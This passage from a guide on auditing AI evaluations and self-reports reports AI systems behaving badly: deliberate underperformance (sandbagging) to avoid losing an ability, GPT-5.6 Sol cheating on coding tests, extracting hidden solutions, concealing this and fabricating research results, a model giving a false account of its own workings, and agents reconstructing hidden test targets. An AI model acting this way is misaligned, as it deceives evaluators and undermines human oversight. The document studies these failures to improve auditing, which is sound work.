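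Self-reports raised the misconduct scores of Llama and Qwen a little, but most of the differences were within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. Training the models to describe their own behaviour made the reports more specific. For Llama and GPT-OSS, the auditor then relied on the reports more, even where they had become less accurate. Detailed reports look more useful than vague ones, so anyone who uses inaccurate ones as leads may investigate the wrong thing.

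One of GPT-OSS-20B's reports also contains a false account of how the model works. Asked about a scenario in which a spreadsheet row hid a destructive command, the model described a "policy engine" that checks requests against a policy database, and concluded that it could not run the command. GPT-OSS-20B is a single language model with no such database. It behaved safely in that audit, so its prediction was correct despite the false explanation. However, a version of the model with extra training wrote a script that would run the command and began to execute the script. An auditor who applied the original model's prediction to the retrained version would have been wrong.

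People may also give too much weight to a lead that a model supplies. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave 71 human auditors AI agents that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the auditors frequently accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. The agents were assessing another system rather than themselves, but auditors who treated self-reports the same way would record a model's unchecked admissions as findings.

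### Training models to confess

If training can teach a model to give favourable accounts of its conduct, it might also teach honest ones. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After the model answers, it receives a further prompt to write a confession, an account of whether the answer complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

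The team trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on kinds of tasks that the training had not covered. The tests measured made-up facts, failures to follow instructions, scheming (covertly working against its instructions) and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend). When the model misbehaved, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

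Averaged over the tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Because that percentage counts cases where there was nothing to confess, the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. An auditor therefore needs each test's rate of confession among actual violations, as well as the rate of confession in runs without violations.

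The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way for the model to earn the confession reward. This is most plausible for blatant violations that the judge can easily recognise. When the judge misses a subtle violation, it may reward a false denial as honest, so training reinforces the dishonesty it was meant to remove. A model also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognise. Confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it, because the reward for the original answer does not change.

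After confession training, an auditor needs to measure the model's admission and false-admission rates again. The tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Violations should be rarer in ordinary work, so false confessions could outnumber true ones there even if the false-admission rate is low. If only 5 of the 1,000 runs above had contained violations and the model had confessed in 1% of the clean runs, about 10 confessions would be false and at most 5 true.

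### When failure may be deliberate

Evaluators may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do a task if it performs badly on purpose, a behaviour researchers often call sandbagging. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove that ability.

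If the model is holding back, 200 straight failures still limit its success rate to about 1.5%, but this is its success rate when it may not be trying. Suppose it would solve the task in 60% of serious attempts but makes a serious attempt in only 2% of runs. Its success rate in the test would be 1.2%, and it would fail 200 times in a row about 9% of the time. If it never makes a serious attempt, its failures provide no information about its ability, however many there are.

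An auditor cannot rule out deliberate failure by asking the model whether it tried its best, because whatever led it to fail on purpose could also lead it to deny doing so. The failed attempts and the statement "this is beyond me" may have the same cause, so the auditor should not treat them as independent evidence. An admission of holding back would be valuable, and the auditor could check it by changing the prompt or briefly training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its score rises sharply.

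Poor performance can have ordinary causes, such as refusals and weak prompts, and an evaluator should rule these out before suspecting that the model failed on purpose. Whatever the cause, the model's agreement that it cannot do the task should add almost nothing to a claim of inability. Passing sound hidden tests is stronger evidence about ability, because a model cannot pass them by trying to fail.

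### How cheating changed a capability estimate

If a model cheats, a high score can be as misleading as a deliberately low one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

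GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

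An invented example shows how the gap can get so wide. Suppose a model honestly completes 70% of 4-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. If the log of the odds of success falls steadily with each doubling of task length, the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 10 hours. If the model also cheats in another 10% of the 4-hour attempts and 25% of the 16-hour ones, counting those as successes raises the rates to 80% and 65%, and the same calculation gives a time horizon of about 49 hours. Because the model now passes more than half of the longest tasks, the evaluator has to extend the curve to lengths that nobody tested, where small changes in its slope change the estimate a lot. METR's 270 hours is this kind of extrapolation, because its longest tasks take about a day.

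METR checked for cheating itself and did not have to rely on the model's word. It had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the text the model produces while working towards an answer. An evaluator who asked the model after each run whether it had cheated, and accepted every denial, would count each run with a false denial as a success and move the estimate towards the higher figure. The Decoder reports that the model also tried to hide what it had done. That differs from answering a direct question falsely, but it is a good reason to put little trust in a denial.

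The lower figure isn't a safe estimate of the model's capability either. The model may have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated, and scoring those as failures understates its capability. Leaving out every task on which it cheated would overstate its capability if it cheats more often on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. To find out what the model can do, the evaluator would have to close the loophole and run the same tasks again.

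The developer's own account was consistent with this. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card, the document published with the model, as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." This is OpenAI's finding about the model, not the model's self-report. Like a model's admission, it deserves more weight than a denial would, because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. That is a reason for some caution, although the published findings were unflattering.

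### Claude's rating of its own share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

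Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. It reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. No measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This is a looser kind of self-report than an agent's statement about its own run, because the rater may not be the model that did the work. But the rater belongs to the same family, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges favour models related to them. The records may also be incomplete. Someone might write on Slack that Claude built a data pipeline and not mention that an engineer spent an afternoon correcting it. Even a fair rater would then put the task at AL4 when it belonged at AL3.

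The rater placed less than 1% of February's work at AL4. If the same rater used the same instructions in both months, a constant tendency to overrate would have raised the February figure too, so the rise to 26% in August is fairly good evidence that something changed. It is weaker evidence of how much changed, because August probably contained many more tasks close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where the rater could most easily make mistakes. The argument also fails if Anthropic used a newer model to rate August's work.

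A modest amount of human rating would make the figure much more credible. Suppose people rated 100 of the tasks that Claude had placed at AL4 and 100 that it had placed lower, without seeing its ratings. If they agreed that 80 of the first group belonged at AL4, and moved 5 of the second group up to it, the corrected share would be

0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.05 = 24.5%

The errors nearly cancel, so the headline figure barely changes. If people confirmed only 40 of the first group and moved none of the second, the share would be about 10%. The press reports of the index do not describe such a comparison.

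Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, adds that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could do this kind of rating from the original records. Until someone does, the 26% is best read as Anthropic's estimate of a trend, and it would be unwise to base a decision on whether the true figure is above 20%.

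### Human reports have some of the same faults

Asking staff about a model does not necessarily produce better evidence than asking the model itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

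METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options. It also pointed to its earlier research, which showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as negative, which matters in a small survey. If 20 people answer and none reports that a model could replace a researcher, the share of all staff who would report it could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if every employee agreed, they could all be wrong about what the model can do.

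METR also criticised the argument for not accounting for the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before it can automate all of it. A yes-or-no question about full automation would not reveal that speed-up, much as asking whether an agent "cheated" can fail to reveal a shortcut that broke no rule.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the conclusion does not extend to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

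METR's recommendations included more respondents, different framing, finer response options and other sources of evidence. A larger sample would help a staff survey more than it would help the automation index, because each added employee brings separate experience of the model, and some will have seen it fail where others saw it succeed. Having the same model rate more records for the index would reduce random error but would not remove any leniency in that model's judgement.

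## Weighing the evidence in a worked audit

Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example are programming tasks, and the developer claims that self-repair lifts its model's success rate from 40% to 56%. The model's first programs failed hidden tests on 120 tasks. For each failure, the developer told the model that its program had failed and asked it to explain the error and write a new version. This fixed 32 of the programs, which brought the total number of successes to 112 out of 200.

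The arithmetic is right, but any second attempt might have fixed some of those tasks. The auditor therefore gives the model one blind resample on each of the same 120 tasks. This fixes 28 and brings the total to 108, or 54%. Repair gains 16 points over no retry but only 2 over a blind resample. Both methods also rely on the tests to identify the failures, and without the tests the model reaches only 42.5%.

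### Is the 2-point difference real?

Each of the 120 tasks had one repair and one resample, so the auditor can compare them task by task.

| | Resample passed | Resample failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair passed | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Repair failed | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 28 | 92 | 120 |

McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two methods on the same tasks, uses only the 20 tasks where the results differ. If the methods were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour repair as resampling, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 12 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 25%. Doubling it allows for an equally uneven split the other way:

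p = 2 × [C(20, 12) + C(20, 13) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.50

Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. Repair would have needed to win 15 of the 20 disagreements to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

The number of tasks on which the methods agree does not affect the test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's failures and breaks one of its successes. That split of 8 to 1 gives p = 0.04, which is much stronger evidence than a split of 12 to 8 in a set ten times as large.

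A p-value of 0.50 doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of resampling to about 6 in favour of repair.

### How many tasks the auditor would need

On each task, repair does better than resampling (+1), worse (−1) or the same (0). If the methods disagree on a share d of all tasks, the average of these values over N tasks has a standard error of about √(d/N). To detect a true difference δ in 80% of audits, at the usual 5% significance level, δ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for N gives

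N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

Here the methods disagreed on 20 of 200 tasks, so d is 0.10. For a difference of 2 points,

N = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960

This is nearly ten times the number of tasks the auditor has. With 200 tasks, the smallest difference the audit would detect 80% of the time is about 6.3 points.

Comparing the methods on the same tasks already greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, since using a separate set for each method would require about 9,700 tasks per set. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes an easy mistake in adapting calculators made for separate sets. With three of the five calculators and formulas compared, the mistake gives only half the required number of tasks, which would be about 980 here.

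The disagreement rate matters as much as the number of tasks. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found that a 3.0-point gain was more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the methods behind the smaller gain disagreed less often. The formula also assumes the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came from a few code projects, the auditor would probably need more tasks.

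The auditor would need 1,960 tasks if the true difference were 2 points, but this figure is not evidence that the difference is that size. The auditor would do better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to the firm. If the firm would adopt repair only for a gain of 5 points, a little over 300 tasks would be enough at the same disagreement rate. They would produce about 30 disagreements, with repair winning three for every one that resampling wins. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, also gives about 30 disagreements for a three-to-one split, using the exact test.

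Retrying the same 120 failures more times would take less work than collecting new tasks and would reduce the random variation in each result. But it would not show whether the result holds on other tasks.

### Four verdicts

The developer can claim that the system does these tasks at the stated rate, as long as the claim includes the tests and the retry. It cannot credit self-repair with the 16 points, because fresh attempts gained 14 of them. An auditor could defend this sentence:

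The system solved 112 of 200 tasks (56%, 95% interval 49% to 63%) when it was allowed one repair on each task whose first program failed an outside test. It solved 54% when it made a fresh attempt instead of a repair. The audit could not establish which method is better.

This holds only if the tests are sound. If they wrongly pass 5% of faulty programs, four or five of the 32 repairs that passed are probably still faulty, and the auditor can find them only with other tests.

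The auditor should reject any claim that a program is correct because the model approved it. The model's "correct" verdicts had a likelihood ratio of only 1.17, and the auditor has no verdicts on the repaired programs.

> Of the first programs that the model called correct, 44% passed the tests, so its approval should not replace testing.

The audit also provides very little evidence that the model cannot do the remaining tasks. Repair alone left 88 tasks unsolved, and one fresh attempt at each solved eight. The model has now failed each of the other 80 three times. Even if the three attempts were independent, a model that solves a task 63% of the time would fail it three times in a row in 5% of cases.

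The model failed 80 of the 200 tasks on all three attempts, which does not show that it cannot solve them.

These scores provide no evidence about whether the model followed the rules. If nobody has searched the run logs, the auditor should say so, because a reader may otherwise assume that no violations were found.

> The audit reached no conclusion about rule-breaking, because nobody checked the complete run logs against the model's permissions.

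### Conditions that could change the verdicts

Each of the following conditions can overturn a particular claim, so an auditor needs only those that bear on the claim at hand.

| Test condition | What the auditor does | Claim it can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| No outside signal | Lets the model decide which answers to revise and when to stop | The model corrects its own errors |
| Equal cost | Spends the same tokens or money on fresh attempts | Repair is the better use of the budget |
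| Placebo | Reports the failure without details and asks for no diagnosis | The feedback or the model's diagnosis produced the gain |
| Unseen tests | Scores the programs on tests that played no part in the loop | The repaired programs are correct |
| Harder tasks | Repeats the measurements on tasks like those the firm will face | The gain, or the model's reliability as a judge, carries over |
| Own against others' work | Has the model judge its own outputs and comparable ones by other models | The model is an impartial reviewer |
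| Fresh context | Has the model review the same output in a new conversation | The model's approval doesn't depend on seeing the output as its own |

The auditor has so far removed the outside signal and matched the number of attempts, but not the number of tokens used. At the 450 tokens per repair and 300 per fresh program assumed earlier, 120 repairs use as many tokens as 180 fresh programs. The extra 60 programs would need to solve only four more tasks for resampling to match repair, and five to surpass it.

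The placebo is the easiest condition to add from the four-condition design for isolating the useful part of the feedback. It might matter even though repair and resampling came out nearly equal, because a useful diagnosis could be offsetting the harm of seeing the failed program.

### Does the score measure the claimed ability?

"Protocol validity" is the name Shao and colleagues give to their rule that a test must make the claimed ability necessary for success. Their audit method, HackDetect, calls a score misleading if the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. (A broken grader can also produce a misleading score with no action by the agent.) An agent that opens a file of answers but doesn't use it in its submission keeps its score. If there is a comparable score without the shortcut, the inflation is

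G = score with the shortcut − score without it

In the worked audit, the possible shortcut is the tests' signal about which programs failed. If the developer claims that the model works well with a good test suite, the signal is part of the system and not a shortcut. If the claim is that the model corrects its own errors, the model has to find them itself, but here the tests found them. In that case, G is 56 − 42.5 = 13.5 points, or 27 tasks. With the signal, the model repaired 32 programs instead of 9 and avoided breaking 4 correct ones.

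To apply the method, the auditor would need the task description, full transcript, submitted program and grader's record for every run. The auditor would check both the successful resamples and the successful repairs for shortcuts. If five of the 32 repairs relied on copied answers or code written only to satisfy the tests, and none of the resamples did, repair would fall behind resampling.

Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on 53 science runs that people had labelled. It found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a published solution, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. It also matched all 21 human labels on a set of machine-learning tasks. But none of the 352 misleading runs that Shao and colleagues sorted by type involved information leaking through feedback. Their example of such a leak comes from another team's benchmark, where an agent reconstructed hidden targets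 from error reports over more than 400 submissions. A single notice of failure per task reveals far less. It is therefore unknown how well HackDetect would detect leaks in a repair loop.

### How independent is the evidence?

Figures reported by an outside auditor with reliable records deserve more trust than the same figures reported by the developer alone. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and who could have altered the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three because, they argue, someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness.

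The worked audit might receive these grades:

| Evidence | Control | Technology | Records | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own report of success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An outside firm, paid by the developer, has the same model review the provider's logs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The firm runs its own independent tests on programs from those logs | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The same tests, on signed records whose later alteration an outside witness could detect | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

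Reviewing the work in a fresh context would not raise the grade, because the reviewer would still be the same model. Nor would adding reviewers of the same kind remove the faults they all miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula for this from reliability engineering. If a share γ of faults escapes every such reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses any other fault with probability q, the chance that a fault escapes k reviewers is

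γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

The proposal is useful as a checklist, but nobody has tested whether audits with higher grades catch more faults. The paper's best-known figure is that a typical internal audit using the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the visible faults the agent missed. That figure is calculated from values the authors assumed, and other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The authors describe an experiment with planted faults that could measure the real values, but they have not run it. The only outside application is by a company that graded its own systems.

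The paper's calculations also count against using the lowest score as a threshold. An audit graded 2 on every scale gets a higher overall grade than an internal team graded 1, 3 and 3, but it catches 45.8% of faults in its worst category, while the internal team catches 51.6%. The paper's model also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything would look perfect. An auditor should therefore report all three grades, along with any measured detection and false-alarm rates for the reviewer.

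Ghanem and Al-Bander separately require each important record to include a statement of whether it is complete, what it covers and what it leaves out. This would matter for the verdict on rule-breaking, because a transcript cut off at a size limit can have a valid signature but be missing the step where the model opened the answer file.

An auditor's independence cannot make up for a poor comparison. A fully independent auditor who compared repair only with no retry would still report a gain of 16 points. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes levels of assurance, but they are for audits of safety and security practices across a whole company. They would not settle how much this repair loop adds.

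### What the report must disclose

ISED, a Canadian government department, published a minimum list for evaluators in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* It covers the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. For a claim about self-repair, the report should include:

- the exact claim and the decision it is meant to inform
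- the model version, prompts, temperature, tools and token limits
- the signal that selected outputs for retry, the stopping rule and everything the model saw before each retry
- the number and cost of attempts for each method
- the number of tasks that both methods solved, that only one solved and that neither solved
- which tests selected or guided the retries, and which served only for scoring
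- confidence intervals, and the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect
- who ran and paid for the audit, who held the logs, and whether the logs are complete

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, adds that evaluators who refine a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If the developer had tried ten repair prompts on these 200 tasks and reported the best one, luck alone could explain the 2-point advantage over resampling.

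The auditor need not publish the hidden tests, since later models could train on them. ISED suggests describing how evaluators built and validated sensitive test material, and sharing the details only with vetted recipients. A second auditor could then rerun the comparison without making the tests public.
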